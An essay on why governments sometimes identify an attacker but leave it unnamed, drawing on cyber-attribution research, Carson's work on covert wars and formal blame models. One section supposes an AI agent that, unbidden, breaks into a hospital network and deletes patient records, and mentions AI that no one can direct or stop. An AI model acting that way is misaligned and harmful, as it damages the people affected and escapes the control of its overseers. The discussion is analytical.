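# Why states sometimes choose not to name an attacker, and whether the same would happen with harm caused by AI

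## What it means to leave an attacker unnamed

Soviet pilots fought American pilots over North Korea during the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. American intelligence agencies knew this by early 1952 at the latest (Winter-Levy 2019, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*), and the US government kept it from the public for about half a century.

Tacit non-attribution occurs when a government has identified a culprit but chooses not to name it, without any explicit agreement to stay silent. Both sides kept quiet about the Soviet flights over Korea. The political scientist Austin Carson, whose book *Secret Wars* (2018) examines such cases, calls this kind of mutual restraint between rivals "collusion", by which he means mostly unspoken cooperation rather than a secret deal.

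### Attribution and its parts

Attribution is the process of deciding who is responsible for a hostile or harmful act. Much of the careful writing about it concerns cyber attacks, where nothing visibly identifies the attacker. *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (Kastelic, 2022), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, divides the process into technical, legal and political parts.

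For the technical part of identifying an attacker, investigators examine the malicious software, the servers that controlled it and the internet addresses it used. They also consider weaker evidence, such as the hours the operators worked or the language their keyboards were set to.

Lawyers then ask whether the act counts as the act of a state. The injured state needs a link, for instance that the hackers belonged to a state agency or acted on its instructions. An attack from a country's territory, or by a hacker who holds its passport, is not enough. The law is unsettled on how close the link must be. The International Court of Justice has held a state responsible only where it directed or enforced the specific unlawful acts. In 1999, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control", which means equipping and financing an organised group and also helping to plan its activity.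 The victim needs a finding that the act was a state's before it can take countermeasures, which are steps that would break international law if they were not a reply to an earlier wrong. It can expel diplomats without such a finding, because that is unfriendly but lawful.

The political part is deciding whether to assign responsibility, and in front of whom. Kastelic notes that states have no obligation to assign it.

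In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin invents a case to show how much the possible answers to who is responsible for an attack can differ. Someone breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman called Karen. A man called George, who is in Greece, has taken over her machine. George is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group. Two weeks before the break-in, the head of that group had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service, who mentioned having problems with some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco.

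An investigator can attribute an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, or to the party ultimately responsible. Technical evidence leads to the machines and perhaps, with other intelligence, to George, but it does not establish whom he was acting for. Lin thinks one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that choosing among them takes political judgement as well as facts.

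### Knowing a name and saying it

Public attribution is an official public statement that names the party held responsible. In *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, cyber conflict researcher Florian Egloff distinguishes establishing what happened from the later work of shaping how others interpret it. Public attribution is part of that later work, which a government can choose never to begin even after it has established what happened.

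A state can also wait before naming an attacker. Egloff and Smeets describe a Dutch case from 2018 in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*. On 13 April, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four men from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a car parked near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The Dutch also had the men's passports, their phones and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to the Moscow airport, so they were about as certain as this kind of work allows. The government waited almost six months, until 4 October, to tell the public, and spent part of that time persuading other states to speak up on the same day.

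### Four choices open to a victim

In *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?*, Baram (2021) lists four options a government has after a cyber attack. They also apply reasonably well to other kinds of attack.

Under full concealment, the government does not even say that an attack took place. This works only if nobody else reveals the attack. Germany could not have hidden the hacking campaign against its politicians before the September 2021 election, because the security company FireEye had made it public in April.

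Governments use partial concealment when people can see the damage. They admit the damage but attribute it to another cause. Sommer and Baram, in *The Blame Game*, imagine a nationwide power cut that officials blame on a technical failure. Confirmed examples are hard to find, presumably because a successfully concealed attack looks like an accident. Baram suggests one possible case, the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. This is conjecture, supported only by the suspicion of outside experts. The head of the US Navy and a team from US Cyber Command reported no evidence of a cyber attack, so the case better illustrates how easily people suspect concealment after an accident.

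A government can also disclose an attack without naming the attacker. In July 2018 Singapore announced that intruders had stolen 1.5 million medical records, including the prime minister's, from SingHealth, the country's largest health care provider. The head of Singapore's cyber security agency said the attack was deliberate, well planned and not carried out by casual hackers or criminal gangs. He declined to say more, citing operational security.

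Finally, the government can publicise the attack and name the attacker, as Germany did on 6 September 2021 when it blamed the GRU for the campaign against its politicians.

Baram's list sorts governments by what they say publicly, so it can't be used to tell whether they know who attacked them. A government that conceals an attack, or announces one without naming the attacker, practises tacit non-attribution only if it has identified the attacker. Singapore may have identified its attacker in 2018, but its statement is also what one would expect from a government that had only ruled out amateurs.

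The list also has no separate entry for private attribution, in which the accuser tells the culprit, an ally or a regulator whom it holds responsible, but doesn't tell the public. This can accompany any course that leaves the public without a name. Kastelic expects a private accusation to strain relations less than a public one and to give the two sides a chance to go through the evidence. Egloff and Smeets add that a government can complain privately first and go public if the behaviour continues. They also warn that a culprit used to private complaints may see a public one as deliberate escalation. To the public, a government that has protested privately looks the same as one that has done nothing.

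### Silence and what resembles it

Real uncertainty about who carried out an attack most closely resembles tacit non-attribution. Lin holds that every attribution carries some doubt, and attackers try to increase it by routing traffic through other people's machines or planting clues that point to someone else. Misattribution, or blaming the wrong party, can have serious consequences. Kastelic points out that a state breaks international law itself if it takes countermeasures against the wrong country. A government with weak evidence therefore has a good reason to stay silent that has nothing to do with protecting anyone.

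A victim may also not know it was attacked. Investigations usually begin when someone notices a computer behaving abnormally, so an attack that goes unnoticed is unlikely to be investigated at the time, though clues can surface long afterwards. A government that doesn't know about an attack leaves the attacker unnamed without choosing to.

A government can also name a hacker group without naming a state. In July 2025 Singapore's minister for home affairs, K. Shanmugam, announced that a group known as UNC3886 was attacking the country's vital infrastructure. RUSI's *What Singapore's First Public Cyber Attribution Tells Us* describes this as the first time that Singapore had called out a China-linked group, but Shanmugam did not mention China. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, reports that when journalists asked him about the alleged link the next day, he called it "speculative"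 and said he did not want to discuss whom the group was linked to. RSIS discusses the episode under the heading of technical versus political attribution. Singapore had made a public attribution by Egloff and Smeets's definition, under which pointing to a specific perpetrator is enough. In Lin's scheme, it had named George but not the ultimately responsible party. It is not publicly known whether the government had privately identified that party.

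Outsiders can rarely tell these situations apart at the time, because the visible behaviour is the same. They also can't rely on the government's own account, because, as Baram notes, a victim may pretend not to have noticed an intrusion so that it can keep watching the intruder.

The Korean case shows how much evidence it takes to establish later that a government knew who its attacker was and kept quiet. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, recounts that researchers in the early 1990s learned from former Soviet pilots and Soviet archives that Soviet airmen had fought Americans for two years. To find out what Washington had known, historians needed American intelligence documents, which showed after their declassification that US officials had known of the Soviet role and had worked to keep it secret. Until then, the public record was wrong as well as incomplete. The US Air Force's official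 history of the war, published in 1983, still suggested that the pilots were Chinese, according to The Washington Times (2003), so even a careful reader would have had no reason to suspect that officials were withholding the attacker's identity.

Other kinds of evidence can arrive sooner, but each has a weakness. A leak may show that officials had identified an attacker, but it seldom includes their discussion of why they withheld the name. Memoirs offer reasons, but the people who write them have reputations to protect. An official inquiry that can demand documents is probably the best of these, and it can also establish that there was nothing to hide.

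This biases the list of known cases. Dan Reiter, a political scientist reviewing Carson's book in H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), warns that states that wanted secrecy often conceal or destroy the record afterwards, and that evidence may be thinnest for operations that are recent, small or run by authoritarian governments. Carson replies in the same roundtable that, if his findings are right, widely used datasets on war have misreported who fought whom. He said in an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019), that scholars have little way of reading covert signals between states under President Trump until governments declassify the records. The confirmed cases of tacit non-attribution are therefore mostly old, and nobody knows how many others there are.

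### Open secrets, escalation and common knowledge

An open secret is a widely known act that the governments concerned do not officially acknowledge. An office has an open secret when everyone knows that the director's son got his job through his father, but no one mentions it at meetings. Reiter compares governments' open secrets to the "elephant in the room" and asks why a denial should matter if nobody believes it.

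States sometimes leave an attacker unnamed partly to avoid escalation, in which a conflict grows in scale, spreads to new places or involves new kinds of weapons. In a limited war, outside powers deliberately hold back part of their strength to prevent escalation. Domestic hawks, the people within a country who press its leaders for a harsher response, make holding back more difficult.

The other part concerns common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose every guest at a dinner notices that the soup is burnt. Each can keep eating and wonder whether the others have noticed. Once somebody says it aloud, nobody can pretend not to know, and the host has to respond. An official accusation can likewise end the pretence and force a government to respond, even if it adds no new information. Reiter's puzzle is that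 governments still decline to admit some covert wars that already seem to be common knowledge. Winter-Levy describes one effect of that refusal, citing the legal scholar Alexandra Perina's argument that if a state does not admit what it is doing, the act cannot count as evidence of the state practice from which customary international law forms.

### What there is to name when AI causes harm

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on its own on computers or networks. Suppose one breaks into a hospital's network and deletes patient records. A government that investigates could name the AI system, the company that built or ran it, or a state. These options follow Lin's distinction between the machine, the person and the ultimately responsible party. He was writing about human hackers, so applying his scheme to AI is an inference.

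Naming the system, the company or the state has different practical consequences. If other hospitals learn which system caused the harm, they can block it. Naming a company gives regulators and courts someone to pursue, and there may be two companies, one that trained the system and another that deployed it. Once a government names a state, the matter becomes diplomatic. The name of a well-known AI model also usually reveals its developer, though not who was running it that day.

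The analogy is weakest when it comes to George, because somebody in Lin's story wanted the break-in, whereas an unauthorised AI action is a harmful act by an AI agent that neither its developer nor its user intended. Lin observes that attribution usually becomes a concern once investigators have found foul play, and that ordinary malfunctions do not normally raise it. An agent that breaks into a hospital without being told to is neither clearly foul play nor clearly an ordinary malfunction. Its actions would also be harder to attribute legally to a state, because legal attribution, as Kastelic describes it, depends in practice on a human being whom investigators can tie to the state. With uncontrolled AI, a system that no person, company or state is able to direct or stop, there might be no operator to find, although someone would still have built it.

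Lin also imagines a warship from the fictional country of Elbonia firing a missile at an American ship, after which Elbonia says that the captain acted on his own. By international convention, states answer for their armed forces, so Elbonia must prove the claim, perhaps by prosecuting the captain or handing over the ship's message traffic. Lin finds it unclear how such conventions apply to cyber incidents, and it is surely no clearer how they apply to AI agents. A company or a government could say that its agent had acted on its own, and outsiders would need the agent's logs to check.

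A government can also identify an attacker only in part. It could name the AI model without saying who was running it, or blame a company without naming the state behind it. Singapore similarly named UNC3886 but would not discuss whom the group worked for.

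## Why rivals keep each other's secrets

According to Carson's *Secret Wars*, Washington and Moscow both kept quiet about Soviet pilots in Korea because they feared a much larger war and had reason to think that publicity would make one more likely.

### From a covert intervention to a shared silence

Carson's account begins when an outside power decides to help one side in a local war already under way. It can intervene openly or covertly. Carson defines an intervention as covert when the outside power hides its role and also avoids acknowledging it. For example, the power might send unmarked weapons, or soldiers it calls volunteers or military advisers.

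A rival power then finds out about the intervention. Carson expects this to happen almost every time, because an operation that lasts months or years is hard to hide and major powers spend heavily on intelligence. The rival may miss many of the details, but it can usually work out who is behind the operation.

The rival can now expose the intervention or collude. It can expose the intervention by publishing its own evidence or by confirming what journalists have reported. To collude in Carson's sense, it has to keep its evidence private and also deny or stay silent about allegations made by others.

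He compares this to siblings. One knows where the other has hidden Halloween candy, and the other knows about forged homework. Either could tell their parents, but that might bring a reaction neither wants, so both keep quiet.

Such an unspoken arrangement has limits. In the University of Chicago podcast episode *When Governments Share Their Secrets and When They Don't*, Carson concludes from declassified documents that Washington cared a good deal about where the Soviet pilots flew. It could tolerate flights that saved North Korea from defeat. If the pilots had started attacking American troops behind their own front line, he thinks Washington might well have gone public, both to warn Moscow and to win support for retaliating. This is a guess, but it fits his view that such silence lasts only while neither side takes too much advantage of it.

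### Hawks and misread intentions

The larger war Carson has in mind would spread across a region or further, or would involve major powers fighting each other openly and on a large scale. He traces the fear of such a war to the First World War, when leaders saw how easily a regional conflict could grow. He told E-International Relations that leaders blamed miscalculation and pressure from hawks at home, and that covert intervention and collusion emerged as a response.

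If Washington had announced in 1952 that Soviet pilots were killing American airmen, newspapers and members of Congress might have demanded attacks on the pilots' bases. The president would then have had to choose between looking weak and risking war with the Soviet Union. Silence spared him that choice, and it spared Soviet leaders from having to answer a public accusation. Carson applies this to dictatorships too, since a dictator's generals and party colleagues may also want revenge.

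Silence can also make rival governments less likely to misread each other. A government that sees its rival join a war can't tell how far the rival means to go, and may assume the worst. Shulsky (2019), in a review of *Secret Wars*, explains that intervening secretly can reveal limited aims because it handicaps the intervener. The state may have to send a smaller force with weaker weapons and more complicated supply lines, and it gives up the credit for openly standing by an ally. A government determined to win by any means would be unlikely to accept those handicaps, so a rival that detects them has some reason to believe that the intervener wants to keep the war small.

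By staying silent, the rival also passes up a diplomatic and propaganda success. Carson told E-International Relations that exposing the intervention would signal that the rival didn't care much about the limits on the war.

Silence could help with pressure from hawks at home even where there is little risk of misread intentions, and vice versa. Replying to his critics in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020), Carson points out that governments can interpret each other's secrecy whatever the mood at home. He mentions clashes between Iran and the United States in the year before the roundtable, when observers took covert reactions as a sign of wanting to calm things down and open ones as a step towards a wider conflict.

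Sometimes a government even wants its rival to notice a covert operation. Carson told the University of Chicago that he had found American officials discussing covert harassment of North Vietnam that they wanted Hanoi to detect, so that it would worry that more would follow. An open attack would have been a much larger incident.

Carson admits that collusion creates what he calls a moral hazard. A state that feels sure its rival won't expose it risks less by intervening, so it may join wars it would otherwise have stayed out of.

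### Goffman's theatre and Schelling's river

Carson took the idea of a backstage from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described everyday life as a kind of theatre. People on the front stage behave as their role requires, and they keep whatever would spoil the performance backstage. A waiter is polite at the table and complains about the customers in the kitchen. Winter-Levy stresses Goffman's further point that even competitors often help one another save face, because otherwise the occasion cannot continue.

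In Carson's version, the performance is a limited war. The audience is mainly the public at home, and the enemy is a fellow actor who can see backstage. Carson's earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), explains that adversaries can break the war's limits backstage without creating pressure to escalate that their leaders would find hard to resist.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) examined how enemies come to share limits without discussing them. He called the process tacit bargaining and tried it out by giving puzzles to small, informal groups.

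In one puzzle, two players who couldn't communicate each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both chose tails, the prizes were reversed, and if they chose differently, neither got anything. Sixteen of the 22 people playing A chose heads, but so did 15 of the 22 playing B, although matching on tails would have paid them more. Heads seemed the more obvious choice, and B had to go along with it or risk getting nothing.

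In another puzzle, closer to war, two commanders looked at the same map, and each had to send troops to occupy a line. Both wanted as much land as possible, but they also wanted to avoid a fight, which they could do only if their lines matched. Fourteen people on each side put their line along the river. The other 15 people drew 14 different lines.

Schelling concluded that a tacit limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives. His example is poison gas, which the two sides in the Second World War did not use. Enemies can arrive at a rule of "no gas" separately, but they would have had to talk to settle how much gas to allow, where and against whom. He thought the coastline, the river on the northern border and the line between atomic and other weapons helped in the same way in the Korean War. He wrote that his analysis indicated where enemies might find a limit, but gave no new sense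 of how likely they were to find one.

Soviet pilots who fought Americans crossed a line of this kind. By staying silent, the two governments could keep the line in place publicly even as their airmen crossed it. Silence may itself be a limit like "no gas", although Schelling doesn't apply his idea to it. A government can say nothing at all, but once it admits a little, it has no obvious place to stop.

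Goffman and Schelling had noticed the overlap in their work long before Carson combined their ideas. According to *Erving Goffman as Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Jaworski 2019), they first met, probably in 1956 or 1957, when Goffman gave Schelling a copy of his essay "On Face-Work". Schelling later praised it in print as a "brilliant study in the relation of game theory to gamesmanship".

### Why an admission matters when everyone knows

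Open secrets are harder to explain than secrets the public doesn't know. The press covered American aid to the Afghan resistance widely in the 1980s, and Carson counts the operation as an open secret. His other examples include Israel's nuclear weapons and American drone strikes in Pakistan.

Common knowledge partly explains why rivals keep each other's secrets. Suppose most members of a parliament have read that foreign troops killed some of their country's soldiers. Each may believe the story but can't be sure how many of the others believe it or would join a call for retaliation, so whoever speaks first might end up alone. If the defence minister then confirms the story in the chamber, every member knows that all the others heard it too, which makes it much safer to demand a response.

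Schelling made a similar point about revolts. People who are safe only in large numbers need a signal so clear that each can be sure everyone else has read it the same way. The reasoning also applies to official admissions, though he wasn't writing about them. An announcement about the Soviet pilots would have given both governments an audience waiting to see what they did next.

This works less well as press coverage grows. If a story leads the news every night for a month, viewers can be fairly sure that everyone else has seen it, even if no minister confirms it. In his reply in Goddard's roundtable, Carson accepts that wide coverage makes covertness less useful for controlling escalation, though he thinks it still has some use.

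He has another answer that doesn't depend on anyone being ignorant. An intervener that refuses to confirm what the newspapers have printed shows its rival that it still wants the war to stay limited. Because the refusal itself is the signal, it can still work however much the press reports.

That only partly answers Reiter's question about denials that nobody believes. In Goddard's roundtable, he accepts that a public denial can help to control escalation, but notes that people also tolerate such denials in settings that have nothing to do with war. For example, a politician's supporters will often overlook a personal scandal as long as she keeps denying it. Reiter thinks the explanation must lie in psychology and social habit, and that Carson has described one case of a much more general behavior.

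Carson largely agrees. He calls the suggestion "intriguing and timely" and points to Goffman and the social psychologists who followed him. He leaves Reiter's question open but proposes experiments on how officials and the public react to covert acts, open acts and open secrets.

### Two older explanations of secrecy

Before Carson, scholars had explained wartime secrecy in other ways. One explanation is operational security, in which states hide things from their enemies to fight better, as when an army conceals its positions. Carson's example is China's secrecy when it entered the Korean War. Another explanation is that leaders who want to fight hide this from a dovish public. Here Carson cites how secrecy helped American leaders enter the Vietnam War.

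Either could explain why the Soviet Union hid its pilots, but neither easily explains why the United States helped hide them. Carson points out that a government that cared only about military advantage should expose a rival's secret operation to spoil it. A government that wanted to turn the rival's doves against the war should also want to expose it. In the interview with E-International Relations, he adds that the political scientist James Fearon's work makes collusion seem even stranger. Fearon argued that enemies have strong reasons to mislead each other about their strength and determination. A state that catches its enemy doing so would normally want others to know.

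The older explanations also don't fit open secrets well, because secrecy no longer fools the enemy or dovish voters once newspapers have reported the story.

Still, both explanations can account for more silence than Carson's contrast suggests. A victim may have an operational reason to keep an enemy's secret that involves no restraint, such as wanting to go on watching an intruder, as Baram noted of cyber attacks. Shulsky gives a reason connected with doves, which is that a government may hide an enemy's attack because the news would frighten its own public into opposing the war. On that reading, Washington might have worried that Americans would want to leave Korea, not that they would want to bomb Soviet bases. Shulsky also points out that a government shows its weakness when it complains loudly and then does little.

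Carson and the political scientist Allison Carnegie identified a further motive. They found that the US government had sometimes withheld intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes, including Israel's. American leaders feared that exposure would make other states doubt that anyone was obeying the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that some would start their own programmes.

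Carson does not claim to explain all secrecy in war, and he accepts that several motives can be present in the same conflict. A government's silence is therefore not enough to show that it was trying to prevent escalation. Researchers also need records of what officials said to each other at the time. Carson used such records to test his theory on 16 interventions.

The explanations based on hawks and doves may also apply at different stages of a conflict. John Schuessler, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, suggests that the public may be too dovish for its leaders in peacetime and too hawkish once a war has begun. Carson likes this idea, and expects hawks to be most troublesome early in a war, before the two sides have settled on its limits.

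### How much the theory can explain

Schuessler also sees a tension at the centre of Carson's theory, which requires a large war to be both bad for every major power and hard to avoid. If everyone would lose, Schuessler asks, why would hawks have so much influence, and why would rivals find it so difficult to understand each other?

Carson answers by separating intended from inadvertent escalation. A larger war can start without anyone wanting it. One side shoots down an aircraft, the other bombs an airfield, and each step looks like a modest reply to the last. Leaders who see this coming look for ways to regain some control. Carson also assumes that people who call for retaliation may care less than their leaders do about avoiding a large war. These points answer the logical complaint reasonably well.

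Carson's reply does not address Schuessler's other point, which is about the stakes. Schuessler suspects that the rivals Carson studies could show restraint because none of them absolutely had to win. They cared enough about Spain or Korea to intervene, but they could survive losing. Once defeat would be worse than escalation, a state has little reason to hold back. Schuessler therefore doubts that Carson's theory would apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. If he is right, the theory covers only conflicts with moderate stakes.

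Reiter raises a related problem, which is that some military tasks require an army too large to keep secret. By October 1950 UN forces had overrun North Korea, and American troops threatened China's border. China could drive them back only with such an army. Carson agrees that the military task affects whether secrecy is possible, but adds that a government can still refuse to acknowledge troops everyone can see, for instance by calling them volunteers.

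Jessica Weeks, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, doubts that a democratic leader would risk such secrecy. If the public tends to favour a firm response, as Carson assumes it does in these wars, a leader who responds in secret or hides what the enemy has done will seem to be ignoring a threat. The secret may also leak, and voters may resent a leader who bypassed the usual checks, even if they would have supported the policy. Both risks are smaller for autocrats.

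She finds support for her doubts in Carson's own cases. When the United States intervened covertly, it usually also acted openly. The one large exception was Afghanistan from 1980, when Americans were tired of war and unlikely to push their president into another.

Carson concedes that he had not fully worked out the danger of looking passive. He thinks Weeks may have explained why leaders combine open and covert action. President Johnson could show voters the war in Vietnam while keeping the riskier operations in Laos hidden. A president can also privately tell hawkish members of an intelligence committee that he is doing more than it appears. Some leaders care mainly about keeping their jobs, but Carson guesses that few would survive politically after leading their country into a regional or global war.

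Carson deals better with the fear of looking weak than with the fear of getting caught. A closed briefing informs a few legislators but leaves voters uninformed. He told the University of Chicago that he still can't say how to balance democracy against the usefulness of secrecy, and that whatever the reason for a secret, the public loses some of its ability to judge its leaders.

Weeks also questions cause and effect, because leaders partly create the risk of escalation by the interventions they choose. Autocrats may be both more willing to take such risks and better able to keep their interventions secret, in which case the type of government would explain the pattern. Carson replies that opponents and outside powers also shape the risk, and that very different governments behaved alike. Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all intervened covertly, and both Nazi Germany and the United States kept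 quiet about interventions they had detected, so it is hard to attribute the whole pattern to autocracy.

### The conditions for silence

Carson limits his theory to wars in which outside powers run long covert campaigns and a larger conflict is a real possibility. He told E-International Relations that it does not cover drone strikes in Yemen or single raids into Pakistan, where he thinks governments had other reasons for secrecy. But he believes the same logic could apply to civil wars, and to trade disputes in which two governments stay silent about each other's violations.

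Mutual secrecy requires a rival that can notice restraint and return it. In his review of *Secret Wars*, Matthew Hughes observes that covert war signals a country's intentions only if the adversary can understand the signal. The rival also needs something of its own to hold back. Carson gives the example of spies in peacetime. A country that exposes every foreign agent on its territory can expect to lose its own agents abroad, so each side tolerates some of the other's. This tolerance is worthwhile only if the two expect to keep dealing with each other, which is why formal models treat the problem as a repeated game.

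Carson argues that a government is more likely to keep a rival's secret when others who know it are keeping it too. Weeks asks what persuades the others to stay quiet, and Carson's reply doesn't say. Keeping everyone quiet has become harder as more people have become able to find things out. Winter-Levy mentions commercial satellite images, smartphones and Bellingcat, a group of private researchers who apparently identified the Russian agents sent to Britain to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal. Researchers like these have no secrets of their own to protect and aren't trying to stop a war from escalating. Carson expects governments to rely more on open secrets as a result.

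This secrecy also depends on both sides fearing a larger war. If one side would welcome that war, or prefer it to defeat, it gains nothing from keeping the conflict small and may treat the other's silence as permission to go further.

Lastly, publicity has to increase the pressure to escalate, and whether it does depends on the public and the moment. Voters who have just learned of an attack may demand revenge, but they may also not care, or insist on staying out of the fight. If they would react in either of the last two ways, silence still shields the attacker from blame, but it doesn't protect the government from its hawks.

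## Formal models of when to blame an attacker

Carson's theory explains why a government might keep a rival's secret, but not how great the danger must be before silence is the better choice. Game theorists study that question by modeling the attacker and victim as players who each choose the best action for themselves, given what they know. They deduce their results from assumptions and illustrate them with real cases, but have not tested them against how governments behave.

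### The blame game

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker chooses whether to attack. An attack benefits the attacker and harms the victim, who then chooses whether to blame the attacker. Blame can mean a public accusation or a counterattack.

An attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, because it is open to a counterattack or because its diplomatic position is so weak that publicity would harm it. Blame doesn't hurt an attacker if nobody can trace its work with certainty or if the victim has no suitable way to hit back. For example, after North Korean hackers broke into Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States had no comparable target in North Korea. It named the North Korean government and imposed sanctions that Edwards and colleagues call largely symbolic.

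A victim counts as knowledgeable if it can tell whether blame would hurt the attacker. Otherwise it has to rely on an estimate. This definition groups together two quite different kinds of ignorance. The victim may be unable to tie the attack to the attacker convincingly, or it may know who the attacker is but not whether blame would hurt them.

A victim gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker. If it blames an attacker that isn't vulnerable, it looks powerless, or the attacker retaliates. Staying silent also harms the victim, mainly through public outcry. The harm is greater when the victim knows who attacked it, because people ask why the government won't act.

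A knowledgeable victim therefore always blames a vulnerable attacker. If the attacker isn't vulnerable, the victim does best to stay silent, as long as the resulting outcry would harm it less than a futile accusation.

A victim that isn't knowledgeable has to gamble. Let v be the probability, in its estimate, that the attacker is vulnerable. Let g be its gain from blame that hurts, C its cost from blame that doesn't, and n its cost from silence. On average, blame brings v × g − (1 − v) × C, while silence brings −n. Blame pays when

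v > (C − n) / (g + C)

The paper's conclusion gives this fraction with different letters and signs, but the version above follows from the payoffs. With invented values of 20 for g, 60 for C and 10 for n, the victim should blame only if it thinks the attacker is more than 62.5 per cent likely to be vulnerable. If public outcry raises n to 40, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. Edwards and colleagues call a victim whose estimate is above the threshold "confident".

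The attacker decides whether to attack based on how it expects the victim to respond. If blame can't hurt it, it always attacks. If blame can hurt it and the victim is sure to blame it, it attacks only when its gain is larger than the loss from blame. If only a knowledgeable victim would blame it, it attacks when it thinks the chance that the victim is knowledgeable is lower than its gain divided by its loss. With a gain of 20 and a loss of 80, it attacks if it thinks that chance is below one in four.

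| Attacker | Victim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Knowledgeable or confident | The victim would blame, so an attack comes only if the gain exceeds the loss from blame |
| Vulnerable | Neither | The victim would stay silent, so an attack comes unless the attacker thinks the victim may well be knowledgeable |
| Not vulnerable | Knowledgeable | An attack comes, and the victim stays silent if a futile accusation would cost more than the outcry |
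| Not vulnerable | Confident but not knowledgeable | An attack comes, and the victim blames |
| Not vulnerable | Neither | An attack comes, and the victim stays silent |

The clearest case of tacit non-attribution is a victim that knows who attacked it and stays silent. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria at first did not acknowledge the attack. Edwards and colleagues think Syria probably knew who was responsible and knew it couldn't punish Israel, so an accusation would only have made it look weak. They interpret Japan's behaviour similarly. To get a detained fishing captain released, China had stopped exporting rare earths, which Japanese electronics makers needed, and Japan did not directly accuse China.

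Growing public pressure can lead a government to name an attacker after staying silent. In 2016 the US government was slow to blame Russia for breaking into the Democratic National Committee's computers, but it did so as public pressure mounted, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

These readings are plausible, but Edwards and colleagues inferred the costs from what the governments did. They cite no record of what Syrian or Japanese officials were thinking.

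The silence Edwards and colleagues explain also differs from the one Carson describes. In their blame game, a knowledgeable victim never stays silent to protect an attacker that blame would hurt. Washington could have embarrassed Moscow over the pilots in Korea, but on Carson's account it held back because of what might have followed. The game includes retaliation as a possible downside of blame only when the attacker isn't vulnerable, so Korea fits only if one treats the Soviet Union as invulnerable.

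They write that a victim rarely gains from getting better at attribution. That is true against attackers that blame can't hurt, but it doesn't fit their own results for vulnerable attackers, who don't attack if they expect blame and would lose more from it than they would gain by attacking. Elsewhere they say that peace would be more stable if both sides could attribute attacks well. They see a particular danger when only one side can, because the other side is then a likely victim and may attack first since it has little to lose.

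Peace in this game requires both sides to be vulnerable, since either can be the attacker. An accident or a mischievous third party can still break the peace. Suppose a criminal group shuts down a country's power grid, and the government believes a neighbouring state did it. If the government is confident that the neighbour is vulnerable, it blames the neighbour, perhaps by counterattacking. The neighbour, which had done nothing, is now a victim with the same choice, and it may well hit back.

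Blaming one party for another's attack can also help keep the peace. In 2008 a rogue group in Gaza fired rockets at Israel, and Israel warned that it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, accountable for any further attack. Hamas was vulnerable, so it had a reason to restrain the group. Edwards and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Hamas had usually done so.

The blame game has no separate term for the chance that someone else carried out the attack.

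### Several suspects and unreliable evidence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models retaliation when the defender is unsure who is guilty. The model has one defender and any number of possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and it may choose not to. The defender sees only a noisy signal, which represents all its evidence, and then decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

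The signal can mislead the defender about whether an attack happened and who was behind it. In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack that didn't happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired hackers to simulate an attack. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. In a misidentification, it suspects the wrong attacker. In 1998 US investigators first attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out the intrusions.

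The defender wants to punish only the guilty. Baliga and colleagues set the loss from retaliating against an innocent party at 1 and call the benefit of retaliating y. The defender retaliates against a suspect when y is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. If y is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75 per cent sure of the suspect's guilt. An attacker compares the benefit of attacking with how much an attack would raise its risk of retaliation.

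This links the attackers to one another even if they have no dealings with each other. Imagine two states that attack equally often and leave the same traces, and a defender that never has false alarms. After each attack, the defender thinks each state is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If one of them starts attacking three times as often as the other, suspicion of the quieter state falls to 25 per cent. The quieter state then has less retaliation to fear, so it attacks more as well.

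Baliga and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and they typically attack more. This doesn't escalate without limit, because suspicion of each attacker depends on how often it attacks relative to the others, so if all of them double their attacks, none becomes less suspect.

Some attackers make their attacks look like another state's. According to American authorities, the GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Baliga and colleagues find that the states most worth imitating are aggressive ones whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a signal that points to them is especially convincing.

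The same worry can keep a victim from responding. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, an article about the model, recounts a series of break-ins in the early 2000s later called Titan Rain. Hackers stole Army helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter. Investigators traced the attacks to addresses in China, but the United States did not retaliate. Baliga and colleagues suggest that China's reputation made it a tempting cover for other attackers, so the addresses were weaker evidence than they seemed. If they are right, the United States held back at least partly because it was unsure who was responsible.

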